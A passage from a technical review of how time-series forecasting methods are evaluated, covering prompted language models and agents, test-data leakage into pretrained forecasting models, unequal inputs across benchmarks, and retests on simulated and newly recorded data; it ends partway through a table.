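Context can also be numerical. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and imposes known effects of covariates on their output. Each method had to forecast the response to a further change in the covariates. The language models received the series and the covariates as text. Measured against repeating the last value, Claude Opus 4.8 had a skill score of 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%. The best pretrained forecasting models that accept covariates scored 61 to 65%, and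 XGBoost scored 43%. Claude's error was about 21% lower than the best pretrained forecasting model's.

This is the strongest result for prompted language models, because both sides had the same information. It is limited by an untuned XGBoost baseline and by effects that were designed to be regular, always pushing the target in one direction as a covariate grew. All methods also did much worse when the covariates took values outside the range in the history, with skill of −7% to 50%, compared with 48% to 85% for repeated conditions.

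### Agents that call forecasting models

An agent can have another model produce the numbers. To forecast the umbrella's sales, it could send the sales history to a pretrained forecasting model, inspect the result, read that the shop closes in March, and run a line of code that sets March to zero. MoiraiAgent, from Salesforce, combines GPT-5.6 Sol with the forecasting model Moirai-2 and the ability to run code.

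Its overall error in the table is 12% lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol given the same description, and its long-horizon error is 23% lower. This comparison measures the effect of the tools. Liu and colleagues also report a 36% lead over TimesFM-3, but that lead reflects the description as well as the tools, because TimesFM-3 did not receive the description.

Another agent, described in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026), uses pretrained forecasting models as tools and adjusts its choice among them once the outcomes of earlier forecasts are known. In late September 2026, an agent called EXAONE Forecast Agent ranked second on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard by average MASE rank.

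The system in third place, TeeMoE, is built on a language model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B. Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, describe how it forecasts a series without text:

1. Eight pretrained forecasting models each produce a forecast.
2. A boosted-tree model estimates from the history and the forecasts how well each of the eight will rank, and the system weights them accordingly.
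3. It blends the result with a second, published ensemble of ten models.
4. The language model receives a numerical summary of the forecasts and their disagreement, and shifts the blended forecast up or down within a fixed limit.

Because the paper scores the stages separately, it is possible to see where the high rank comes from. A lower average rank is better.

| Configuration | Average MASE rank on GIFT-Eval |
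|---|---|
| Chronos-2 alone | 49.7 |
| Eight models, equal weights | 31.4 |
| TimesFM-3 alone | 29.2 |
| Eight models, learned weights | 22.6 |
| Blend with the second ensemble | 20.7 |
| TeeMoE, after the language model's correction | 20.0 |

The language model accounts for 0.7 of the 9.2 places between TimesFM-3 and TeeMoE. Chen and colleagues caution that ranks don't measure the size of errors, so this share could differ under another metric. They also didn't try using a small network without language training to make the corrections, the kind of test that undermined the claims for Time-LLM. TeeMoE's results on GIFT-Eval are therefore mainly evidence for combining pretrained forecasting models using learned weights.

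On Context is Key, where lower scores are better, the language model accounts for most of TeeMoE's improvement over ensembles of forecasting models. TeeMoE scored 0.115, the Qwen model without its extra training scored 0.151, and the ensembles, which did not use the text, scored 0.283 to 0.292. The best published score was 0.108, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a direct prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.110 when correcting a Chronos forecast.

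### Why model papers include them, and when they are weak opponents

In early 2024, the two main attempts to build a general forecaster without collecting large amounts of time-series data were prompting a language model and adapting its layers. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos with one method of each kind because it offered an alternative to both. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which forecasts how the training of language models will progress, includes language models because they are one way a laboratory could obtain a forecast today. It tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and several open models alongside Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

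Many papers compare new models with much older ones. *T-LLM* (2026) uses CALF, Time-LLM, GPT4TS and UniTime as baselines, all from 2023 or 2024. Beating Time-LLM means beating a method that did no better than its own input and output layers in tests by Tan and colleagues. Similarly, in the 2024 Chronos tests, GPT4TS had a higher (worse) average MASE in both halves of the test than PatchTST, the model from which it borrowed its patches. Both were trained on each dataset. A paper that includes PatchTST therefore gains little by adding GPT4TS.

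A current chatbot is a weak baseline if it receives only the numbers. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol on histories alone, so doing the same is little evidence for a new forecasting model. The comparison becomes informative when the task includes promotions, closures or other known events, and the numerical methods receive the same facts as covariates. If only the language model receives them, the result measures the value of the information. If no method receives them, the test leaves out the main reason for using a language model.

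### Models whose training text covers the test period

Suppose a language model trained on text from 2026 must forecast a shop's 2020 umbrella sales from data up to December 2019. The sales history contains no sign of the coming shop closures, but the training text describes them at length. If the model forecasts a collapse in April, we can't tell from its score whether it forecast well or recalled what happened. The model may also have been trained on the sales series itself, since most benchmark data are public. Developers of pretrained forecasting models can at least list their training datasets, while the makers of closed language models rarely publish theirs.

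The LLMTime paper argues that GPT-3 was unlikely to have memorized the test data, because the number format was unusual and the datasets would have appeared only rarely in its training text. The paper also tests GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training ended in September 2021: road traffic in Istanbul, the share price of the chipmaker TSMC and electricity use in Turkey. GPT-3 matched or beat the baselines on the last 30 values of each. This shows that it can forecast without recalling the data, but 90 values are too few to show how much recall contributed to its scores on the larger collections.

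For Context is Key, Williams and colleagues preferred data recorded after the models they tested were trained, so that the models could not have seen it. Elsewhere they built new series from raw records, such as fire-service logs, or as a last resort added noise or shifted dates. They concede that these measures don't guarantee that the test data was new to the models. Data recorded after a 2024 model was trained may also be in the training text of newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3.6, so part of their improvement over Llama's score could come from exposure to the test period.

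WhatIf-Bench avoids this problem because its outcomes are simulated from effects that its developers imposed. Exposure to the test data is also unlikely to explain much in GIFT-Eval-CTX, where the language models could easily have seen the public test series and still lost when given only the history.

Agents with web access may also find the outcome by searching. The survey of forecasting agents lists benchmarks that filter the web by date, but the filtered results only approximate what was online at the time. Other benchmarks accept only forecasts of events that are still unresolved. This rules out recall but delays scoring, so the chain would need a full year to score one twelve-month forecast.

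## Test data and inputs that favour one side

Pretrained forecasting models can contain information about the test period, because their training series may cover the same months. Methods can also receive unequal inputs. Users give classical methods the season length, newer pretrained models use a much longer history than classical methods, and only some methods can use prices or weather.

### Direct and indirect leakage

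Suppose a benchmark tests forecasts of a retail chain's umbrella sales in 2025. Leakage is direct if developers trained a model on that series, including the 2025 values. It is indirect if they trained it on other series that reflect the same events, such as a rival chain's umbrella sales in the same wet summer. Even without dates or series names, a model that has seen the rival's June sales can use them to forecast the chain's if the two series had a similar shape up to May 2025.

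Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, tested for indirect leakage using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two versions of a small Transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and withheld the S&P 500 for testing. One version had index data up to December 2019, the other up to December 2020. Until 1 May 2020, the version whose data covered the crash had an average error of 190 index points, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. For the rest of the year the two were level. The 2020 index values made up less than 1% of the second version's training observations.

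The experiment covers one series and one crash. It is also close to direct leakage, because one of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, whose 30 companies are nearly all in the S&P 500 too. Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained models to be more susceptible because they can memorize more, but the relevant series also make up a far smaller share of a corpus of millions.

In an experiment on public transport in Madrid, a model trained on bus, road and train traffic forecast metro ridership. Its error was 43% lower when the training series ran through the test period than when they stopped before it. Nearly all of those series moved closely with metro ridership, so 43% is probably near the largest reduction that indirect leakage can produce.

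A local method has neither advantage. If the chain fits ARIMA to umbrella sales up to December 2024, every parameter comes from those sales. Task-specific networks usually avoid leakage too, since their training data stop at the same cut-off. The exception is a benchmark that holds back the last values of each series when the series end at different dates. One product's training data can then cover another product's test period. Leakage therefore lowers the errors of pretrained models but not those of most baselines.

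### Tracing the datasets

Leakage also distorts comparisons among pretrained models, because developers train on different data. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the papers on 22 models that appeared at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. For each model, they recorded which of 401 datasets its developers had used for pretraining, split by date for training and testing, or kept for zero-shot tests. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had never been in any model's training data.

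Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on the Australian electricity demand data from the Monash archive. The same data were split by date for Moirai and kept for zero-shot tests of Chronos and TimesFM. A table that scores all five models on this dataset therefore mixes three kinds of test.

Dataset names don't reliably show which datasets overlap. Monash's "Elecdemand" is a subset of the Australian data with every value divided by 1,000, and the "Electricity" and "ECL" datasets in other collections are the same data. But two collections each have a rideshare dataset from the same source and year, and one covers Uber while the other covers Lyft.

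The solar power data have an even more tangled history:

- Chronos's developers trained it on data from all American states, at five-minute and hourly steps, which they took from the original provider.
- GIFT-Eval tests on the Alabama part alone, at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly steps, which its developers took from another research group's repository.
- The Monash archive has ten-minute and weekly versions of the Alabama data, which Lag-Llama and TTM had in their training sets.

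The TiRex and Toto developers noticed the connection and left the data out of training as a precaution. The TiRex developers added that it was hard to check whether the versions were identical.

How much a model's training data overlaps with test data depends heavily on its developer's choices. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented training sources of six models with a pool of 137 datasets and found overlap on 12 datasets for TimesFM 2.0, 19 each for Chronos and TiRex, 117 each for Moirai-2 and Kairos, and 132 for the first Moirai. The pool includes datasets that Salesforce released specifically for pretraining, so these counts are weak evidence of contaminated test scores. In fev-bench, where all the data are for testing, the reported overlap is 28 of 100 tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 for TimesFM-2.5, 8 each for FlowState and Toto, and none for Chronos-2. A benchmark's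 owner can pick test data that its own models have not seen, which other developers cannot do afterwards.

### How much leakage lowers the error

In most documented cases, it is unclear whether a model did well because of leakage or skill. In one study that Meyer and colleagues cite, Chronos had a percentage error of 4.9 on Spanish electricity data, against 8.1 for the best model without pretraining. The Spanish data were also in the pretraining collection, so Chronos may have won because it had seen the data or because it is good at forecasting electricity demand.

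The first version of TSFM-Bench included three datasets that TimesFM, TTM and another model had been trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that these models had 47 to 184% lower squared error on those datasets, compared with 0.3 to 14% for the best pretrained model on the other datasets. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the first range is probably how much higher the other models' errors were, which would make the reductions 32 to 65%.

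The leakage test in GIFT-Eval is cleaner because it keeps the architecture fixed. Aksu and colleagues compared the original Moirai, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark, with versions they trained from scratch on data without the overlap. According to their appendix on leakage, the benchmark's main results use the retrained versions. The benchmark's test datasets together are less than 0.1% of the size of the original Moirai's training collection.

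Meyer and colleagues reproduce part of the results, and the table shows two datasets from that part. The scores are percentage errors (MAPE) written as fractions. The horizons are 48, 480 and 720 steps, or 4, 40 and 60 hours at five-minute intervals.

| Dataset | Horizon | Small, with overlap | Small, without | Large, with overlap | Large, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle road sensors, 5 minutes | Short | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
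| | Medium | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| | Long | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Shenzhen taxis, 15 minutes | Short | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | Medium | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| | Long | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.14 | 2.24 |

On the Seattle data, overlap cut the large model's error by 61% at the medium horizon but barely cut the small model's. On the taxi data, the models with overlap did worse at the medium horizon.

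Meyer and colleagues report average gains of 8, 15 and 29 percentage points at the three horizons, and of 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one. These averages include a copying error, because several figures for one traffic dataset are identical to those for another at a different horizon. Without those two datasets, the gains are about 8.5, 12 and 20 points by horizon, and about 6.5 points for the small model and 18 for the large one. The gain still grows with the horizon and with model size, but much less steeply.

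Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found no such gain in a newer study of Chronos, *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They used daily rainfall from two groups of American weather stations. They confirmed value by value that Chronos's training files contain the first group's records. The files do not list the records of the second group, which are neighbouring stations typically 39 km away. The researchers scored four sizes of Chronos on both groups, using 512 days of history to forecast the next 64 days.

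Chronos did slightly worse at the stations in its training files than at the other stations, although it should have done better if having seen a record helped. Five other models, whose published training sources list neither group, also found the stations in Chronos's training files harder, so the stations themselves explain the difference. After an adjustment for difficulty, the largest benefit from having seen a record that is compatible with the data is 5 to 6% of Chronos's training loss, but the test could reliably detect only a benefit of 11.5% or more. The study uses training loss rather than MASE because about 73% of days were dry, so nearly every median forecast was zero and MASE barely differed between model sizes.

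Yang and colleagues then introduced known amounts of leakage by further training six models on rainfall data in which some windows were repeated many times. They measured how many exposures a model needed before it began to fit those windows better than unseen ones. The largest Chronos needed 8 to 10, a smaller Chronos 20, TimesFM about 10 and Lag-Llama 80. Moirai showed no effect after 320. The researchers estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the rainfall records only about once. TimesFM was the only model that clearly learned from near-copies and from blends of a window with another series. Its original training also passed over the data several times, so indirect leakage is a more realistic concern for TimesFM than for Chronos.

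The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The original Moirai had trained on whole datasets that the retrained version never saw, so it had also seen earlier months from the same Seattle sensors. Part of its lead may come from having learned the patterns of those roads, which PatchTST does legitimately when someone trains it on the dataset. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring stations over the same years, so anything a model had learned about American rainfall in general cancelled out, leaving only the effect of having seen the exact record. Rainfall is also more erratic than road traffic, so a model can learn less from a single pass.

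The effect of leakage can therefore be larger than most of the leads in published comparisons, as in Seattle, or too small to detect. The amount of overlap between pretraining and test data is not enough to predict how large the effect will be.

### Keeping test data out of the training set

One of three remedies that benchmark designers have tried is GIFT-Eval's separate training collection of 88 datasets. A developer who trains only on this collection can claim a zero-shot result on GIFT-Eval without further checks. But developers don't have to use it, and it is free of test data only for GIFT-Eval. It contains daily M5 sales, daily sales and transactions from the Favorita supermarkets, wind power data from KDD Cup 2022 and hourly electricity load from three energy competitions. At least seven fev-bench tasks draw on those sources at the same frequency.

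Qiao and colleagues built the TIME benchmark from little-used datasets and described it as free of leakage. This was reasonable to expect for models that already existed, although some of the data come from public government sites, where developers could have collected them. Shchur and colleagues object that nothing prevents future models from being trained on these datasets, so TIME will depend on developers' honesty. New datasets that cover past periods also don't prevent indirect leakage, in which a model has trained on related series from the same period.

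Fev-bench relies on developers to report overlap, and requires them to state for every task whether any part of the dataset, including the part before the test period, was in the training data. Shchur and colleagues count the earlier part because a model that has already seen a series is no longer forecasting it zero-shot. They replace the affected scores with Chronos-Bolt's instead of dropping the tasks, because dropping them for one model would leave models with scores on different tasks, and dropping them for all models could shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

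With Moirai-2.0 left out, removing the ten fev-bench tasks with reported overlap with at least one model's training data did not change the order of the remaining models. TimesFM-2.5's skill score rose from 42.2% to 43.0%, and the task-specific TFT's rose from 32.2% to 32.6%. Known direct leakage therefore does not explain the pretrained models' lead over the baselines in fev-bench.

Reports of overlap between training and test data depend on developers' records, which are hard to check, as with the solar data. A low error doesn't prove that a model has seen a series, because smooth seasonal series are easy to forecast anyway. To detect leakage, Li, Xie and colleagues therefore fine-tune a model briefly on a dataset and measure how fast its error falls and how little its weights move. They compare the results with those of reference models that have not seen the data. Their method beat ten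 alternatives, though they had to rely on developers' documentation to decide which datasets had leaked. Yang and colleagues measured only how far the weights moved, which revealed the copies they had planted but not the rainfall records in Chronos's training files.

Only data recorded after a model's training ended rule out both kinds of leakage. Meyer and colleagues want every benchmark to use data recorded after all the models it compares had finished training.

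### The same data at another frequency

For fev-bench, developers need to report overlap between training and test data only when both have the same frequency. They can report no overlap for a model trained on hourly electricity demand, even if a task uses weekly totals of the same demand. Meyer and colleagues would count this overlap as indirect leakage.

Their first reason is that versions of one series at different frequencies remain very highly correlated when matched by date. Their second is that a model that can recognize broad patterns, as its developers promise, should recognize the same trend in hourly and weekly data.

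Shchur and colleagues don't argue for their rule that the same data at two frequencies counts as two datasets, but it can be defended. The hourly file doesn't contain the weekly totals, and the daily cycle that dominates hourly demand disappears in them, so forecasting each is a different problem. Qiao and colleagues define datasets the same way. The rule is also easier to follow, because a developer can compare lists of datasets and frequencies without reconstructing what other people did to the data.

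Fev-bench includes daily and weekly solar power for Alabama. A developer who trained on the five-minute data could calculate the daily values of the test period from them, yet report no overlap if only data at the same frequency count. At least seven fev-bench tasks share both a source and a frequency with GIFT-Eval's training collection, and another eight use half-hourly, daily, weekly or monthly versions of the M5, Favorita and wind power data. A model trained on that collection therefore has at least seven compromised tasks if only same-frequency data count as overlap, and at least fifteen if other frequencies count too.

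Meyer and colleagues are right that the model has received information about the test period, but it is less clear whether the model can use it. Yang and colleagues found that only TimesFM clearly learned from altered copies, and only after at least 16 exposures, but those copies had the same frequency as the original. None of these studies tested resampled copies. Until someone does, an overlap of 0% in fev-bench means only that the developers report no training on those series at that frequency. The model may still have been trained on them at another frequency.

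### Season length and context

Some unequal inputs favour the classical methods. For monthly data, the user sets the season length to 12 in seasonal naive, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and AutoTheta. Suppose the chain has sold a new umbrella for 15 months, with one sharp peak. Seasonal naive repeats the peak twelve months later because of that setting. A pretrained model that receives only the 15 sales figures has to infer whether the peak will return and whether the data are monthly or daily.

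Many pretrained models also get help, through settings matched to the data or extra inputs. Aksu and colleagues chose Moirai's patch length by frequency, from 8 steps for monthly data to 64 for data recorded every few seconds. They gave VisionTS a list of likely season lengths and picked the best one on validation data. TabPFN-TS receives calendar features. Knowing the season length helps classical methods most on short series, because the period is already obvious in a long one, such as ten years of umbrella sales.

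The length of the history has shifted in favour of the pretrained models. In GIFT-Eval's first results, TimesFM read at most 512 steps and the classical methods 1,000, while Aksu and colleagues searched for Moirai's best context between 1,000 and 8,000 steps. In fev-bench, the classical methods still read 1,000 steps, but every pretrained model with a stated limit reads at least twice as many:

| Method in fev-bench | Longest history, in steps | Length on hourly data |
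|---|---|---|
| Classical methods and their ensemble | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| Chronos-Bolt, TiRex | 2,048 | 12 weeks |
| Sundial | 2,880 | 17 weeks |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | 24 weeks |
| Toto, TabPFN-TS | 4,096 | 24 weeks |
| Chronos-2 | 8,192 | 49 weeks |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 16,000 | 95 weeks |

The typical series is longer than 1,000 steps in 53 of fev-bench's 100 tasks, so the 1,000-step limit gives the classical methods less data in those tasks. This probably reduces their accuracy only slightly. An exponential smoothing model with a 24-hour season can estimate its parameters well from six weeks of hourly data, and it could not represent a yearly cycle even with ten years of data. A method that handles several seasons would lose more accuracy, but fev-bench includes none.

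Longer contexts don't explain the pretrained models' lead either. TiRex ranks second under SQL with one of the shortest context limits, and Chronos-Bolt, which has the same limit, has a MASE about 12% lower than the statistical ensemble's.

Task-specific networks have a different advantage because they train on every series in the dataset, whereas a zero-shot model usually receives only the history of the series it is forecasting. Chronos-2 is an exception, because Shchur and colleagues switched on an option that lets it draw on other series in the same batch. A pretrained model without this option has less information about a retailer's catalogue than PatchTST does, even when it forecasts that catalogue more accurately.

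### Covariates

Covariates are the largest documented difference in inputs. In fev-bench, 46 tasks supply them, and 42 of these include covariates that change over time, such as prices or weather. The other four have only fixed features, such as a restaurant's location. Of the two pretrained models that accept covariates, TabPFN-TS uses only those known in advance, while Chronos-2 also uses those recorded only for the past.

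Shchur and colleagues ran both models with and without covariates on the 42 tasks and compared their skill scores under SQL:

| Model | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |

By comparison, letting Chronos-2 and Toto forecast related series jointly added only 0.6 percentage points each on the 35 tasks with several target series.

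Based on these figures, Chronos-2's skill score over all 100 tasks would be about 44.8% without covariates, instead of 47.3%. Its lead over TiRex, which scores 42.6%, would shrink by about half, and its error would be about 19% below TFT's instead of 22%. Covariates therefore matter much more in comparisons among pretrained models than for the lead of those models over trained networks.

The benchmark may also overstate the value of covariates. At least seven of the 42 tasks appear to treat recorded weather as known in advance, including three on European electricity demand and two on solar power. A grid operator would have only a weather forecast, which is least reliable for the later days of a week-long horizon. Using recorded weather gives all methods that accept covariates an advantage over those that don't, but it doesn't favour one covariate method over another.

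A comparison without covariates has the opposite bias. GIFT-Eval, TIME and TSFM-Bench include no covariates, so on these benchmarks boosted trees and TFT would have to forecast umbrella sales without the promotion calendar that a retailer would give them. Covariates can also strengthen classical methods, as they did for Prophet and ARIMA on TempusBench. If the chain already uses its promotion calendar to forecast, the relevant test gives that calendar to every method that can use it.

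## Retests on generated or newly collected data

To avoid testing models on data they trained on, some researchers have generated artificial series, and others have waited for new observations or used private records. These tests are smaller than fev-bench or GIFT-Eval, but several include classical methods, and they help identify when pretrained models forecast better and when the baselines do.

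### Nine generated processes

Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine processes whose formulas they knew. They made 200 series per process at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 steps), and every method forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods were seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and the average of the last three, all from StatsForecast with default settings. On the two seasonal processes, the classical methods received the correct season length of 12. TimesFM-3 received only the history.

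The table shows MASE for the shortest histories and for 96 steps. On processes without a season, seasonal naive repeats the last value.

| Process | TimesFM-3, 24 steps | Best classical, 24 steps | TimesFM-3, 96 steps | Best classical, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation around a mean | 1.417 | 1.485 (AutoARIMA) | 1.307 | 1.324 (AutoARIMA) |
| The same, with carried-over shocks | 1.675 | 1.708 (AutoARIMA) | 1.455 | 1.517 (AutoARIMA) |
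| Wandering level with upward drift | 4.656 | 4.411 (seasonal naive) | 4.023 | 3.871 (combination) |
| Yearly pattern that drifts (seasonal ARIMA) | 1.321 | 1.029 (seasonal naive) | 1.124 | 0.886 (AutoARIMA) |
| Trend and yearly pattern (exponential smoothing) | 1.152 | 1.139 (seasonal naive) | 0.761 | 0.713 (combination) |
| Sudden jump in level | 0.807 | 0.766 (AutoETS) | 0.865 | 0.905 (AutoETS) |
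| Growth that levels off | 1.142 | 1.083 (AutoARIMA) | 0.959 | 0.821 (Theta) |
| Intermittent demand | 0.780 | 0.996 (AutoARIMA) | 0.683 | 0.923 (Theta) |
| Fluctuation with calm and volatile spells | 1.321 | 1.372 (AutoARIMA) | 1.104 | 1.098 (AutoARIMA) |

TimesFM-3 was often not the best method, but it was never far behind the best. Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's MASE by the lowest MASE for the same process and length, which gives 36 ratios per method. The last column leaves out two of the 36 cases, which are seasonal series with only two full cycles of history.

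| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one case. Other pretrained models also had higher worst-case ratios than TimesFM-3, at 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. A chain that forecasts 10,000 products without checking each one may care more about the worst case than about having the best method for any single product.

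AutoARIMA was the only classical method that TimesFM-3 did not clearly beat. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 of the 36 cases and significantly worse in 9. Against the combination, it was significantly better in 27 and significantly worse in 3. An ARIMA model that was given the true structure and only had to estimate its parameters beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 cases with ARIMA data. On short series, then, much of AutoARIMA's disadvantage came from having to choose a structure.

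Ebrahim and colleagues fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five predictions on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts. They expected classical methods to win on data from model families those methods fit, especially with 24 steps of history, and expected the combination to be the hardest to beat. None of the five predictions fully held. The evidence that the protocol came before the forecasts is weak, since local file times put it 22 minutes before the first forecast and the public copy dates from the next day. The team defined the worst-case ratios after seeing the results.

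The ratios also depend on the chosen parameters. When each series drew its own parameters from wide ranges, with or without outliers and extreme shocks, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56, while the lowest worst ratio among the classical methods was between 2.09 and 2.32. TimesFM-3 was also trained partly on artificial series, which may have come from similar processes, though they did not include these series.

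### Observations newer than the models

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, collected data that institutions publish continuously and had every method forecast from 1 January 2026. They compared four classical methods, three models trained on each dataset (LightGBM, N-BEATS and an LSTM recurrent network) and six pretrained models. Google released one of the pretrained models, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026, although they state that all six came out before 1 January. The documented training data for TimesFM-3 do end before the test period, in November 2023.

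The table gives the lowest MASE in each group of methods, picked after the results were known.

| Data | Series | Horizon | Pretrained | Trained on the dataset | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) | 0.870 (N-BEATS) | 0.928 (AutoARIMA) |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) | 1.202 (LSTM) | 1.499 (Theta) |
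| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | 0.786 (LSTM) | 0.746 (Theta) |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | 1.093 (N-BEATS) | 1.191 (AutoARIMA) |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | 0.903 (N-BEATS) | 1.024 (AutoARIMA) |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | 1.227 (N-BEATS) | 1.045 (Theta) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | 2.539 (N-BEATS) | 2.405 (seasonal naive) |

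Moghadasi and Ghaderi count five wins for the pretrained models, one loss and one tie. In the five wins, the best pretrained model's error was 12 to 28% below the best classical method's. Part of that lead exists because the classical methods included no statistical ensemble and the hourly ones modelled only a daily cycle.

Each group has a single cut-off date, so the three hourly groups cover only 1 and 2 January, one of them a public holiday. Theta's win on electricity is therefore based on 46 series over two unusual days. The difference in average rank between Theta and the leading pretrained models was not statistically significant.

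The pretrained models' intervals were too narrow. On average over the seven groups, their 80% intervals contained 71 to 75% of the outcomes, while those of AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta contained 85 to 89%. The pretrained models still mostly had lower quantile loss, because the classical intervals were often far too wide. But a shop that orders up to the top of a pretrained model's interval would run out more often than planned. In the simulation, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 80 to 83% of outcomes on average, so the problem does not appear on all data.

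A live platform avoids the need to establish when a model's training data end. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a system in which participants download the latest observations and must submit forecasts before the next value exists. For quarter-hourly data, they have about 14 minutes. The platform started with 186 series on electricity load, generation and prices in Germany, Finland and the United States. The published results, however, come from a replay of 2025 rather than live forecasts. Each model joined the replay after its release date, and the test covered more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million values.

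Chronos-2, TiRex and Moirai-2 had the highest Elo ratings, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Their MASE values are not comparable, because the models joined at different times of the year. Chronos-Bolt took part in almost every round and had a MASE of 0.723, 26% below seasonal naive's 0.975. Most of the other pretrained models also beat seasonal naive by a wide margin, but both versions of VisionTS++ were rated below seasonal naive.

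In the Danish electricity group, Theta's MASE was 28% lower than seasonal naive's, a gain similar to the 26% that Chronos-Bolt achieved on TS-Arena. The data and dates differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Theta, a classical method that TS-Arena leaves out, could also beat seasonal naive by 26% on energy data.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended live testing to 17 datasets from 11 domains, sampled at intervals from one second to one year. Each model is scored only on tasks issued after it was added to the platform. The researchers found that pretrained models still forecast well on new data but ranked differently than on static benchmarks. This weakens claims that a particular pretrained model is the best more than it weakens claims that pretrained models outperform older methods.

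### Short histories

With 24 months of data and a yearly season, the automatic classical methods did badly. On series generated by an exponential smoothing process, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for seasonal naive. Given a season length of 12, neither AutoETS nor AutoARIMA chose a seasonal model for any of these series. The cause is probably the AICc penalty on parameters. With only 24 observations, a model with 17 parameters would have to cut the squared error by more than 99% to be chosen over one with three.

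A forecaster who knows that the data are monthly can still use seasonal naive, which matched TimesFM-3 on these series and had a 22% lower error on the drifting seasonal pattern. Knowing the season length also makes the other methods look worse, because it lowers the best error they are compared with. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment using a season only if a test detected one in the history, which requires at least three cycles. Seasonal naive could then no longer use the season on the short series, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's error on those series hardly changed, but the worst classical error relative to the best method fell from 2.12 to 1.58, close to TimesFM-3's 1.55, because the best method's error in that case was now much larger.

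The gap is smaller on real data. Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and gave every method only the last part of each history, keeping the scale of MASE the same throughout.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
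| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With two years of data, TimesFM-3's error was 5% below the combination's and 11% below AutoARIMA's. With four years, the combination had caught up.

Jerome and Simon (2026, *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*) asked how much training data older methods need to catch up with pretrained models. On 30 public datasets, they trained seasonal naive, AutoETS, AutoARIMA and XGBoost on the most recent 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the training period. They compared the best of these four with the best of six pretrained models used zero-shot (two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three of Moirai, and Lag-Llama). The pretrained models were ahead at every training size on 16 datasets. The older methods caught up with at most 5% of the data on six datasets and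 needed 20% or more on the other eight. When the older methods were trained on all the data, the pretrained models led on 18 datasets.

The training sizes mean less than they seem to. At every training size, the pretrained models could use the history right up to the forecast, within their context limits. A chain with the full history would also fit AutoARIMA to all of it, so only the comparison with all the data matches a choice the chain would face. AutoETS and AutoARIMA also used at most the last 200 training values, so on long series they estimated the same parameters at every size. For wind power, Jerome and Simon report a break-even point of 6,324 observations, but AutoARIMA used only 200 of them.

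The results with all the data on seven short seasonal datasets point in both directions:

| Dataset | Training values | Best pretrained model | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 quarterly | 26 | 0.279 | 0.564 (AutoARIMA) |
| M4 weekly | 227 | 0.509 | 0.676 (AutoETS) |
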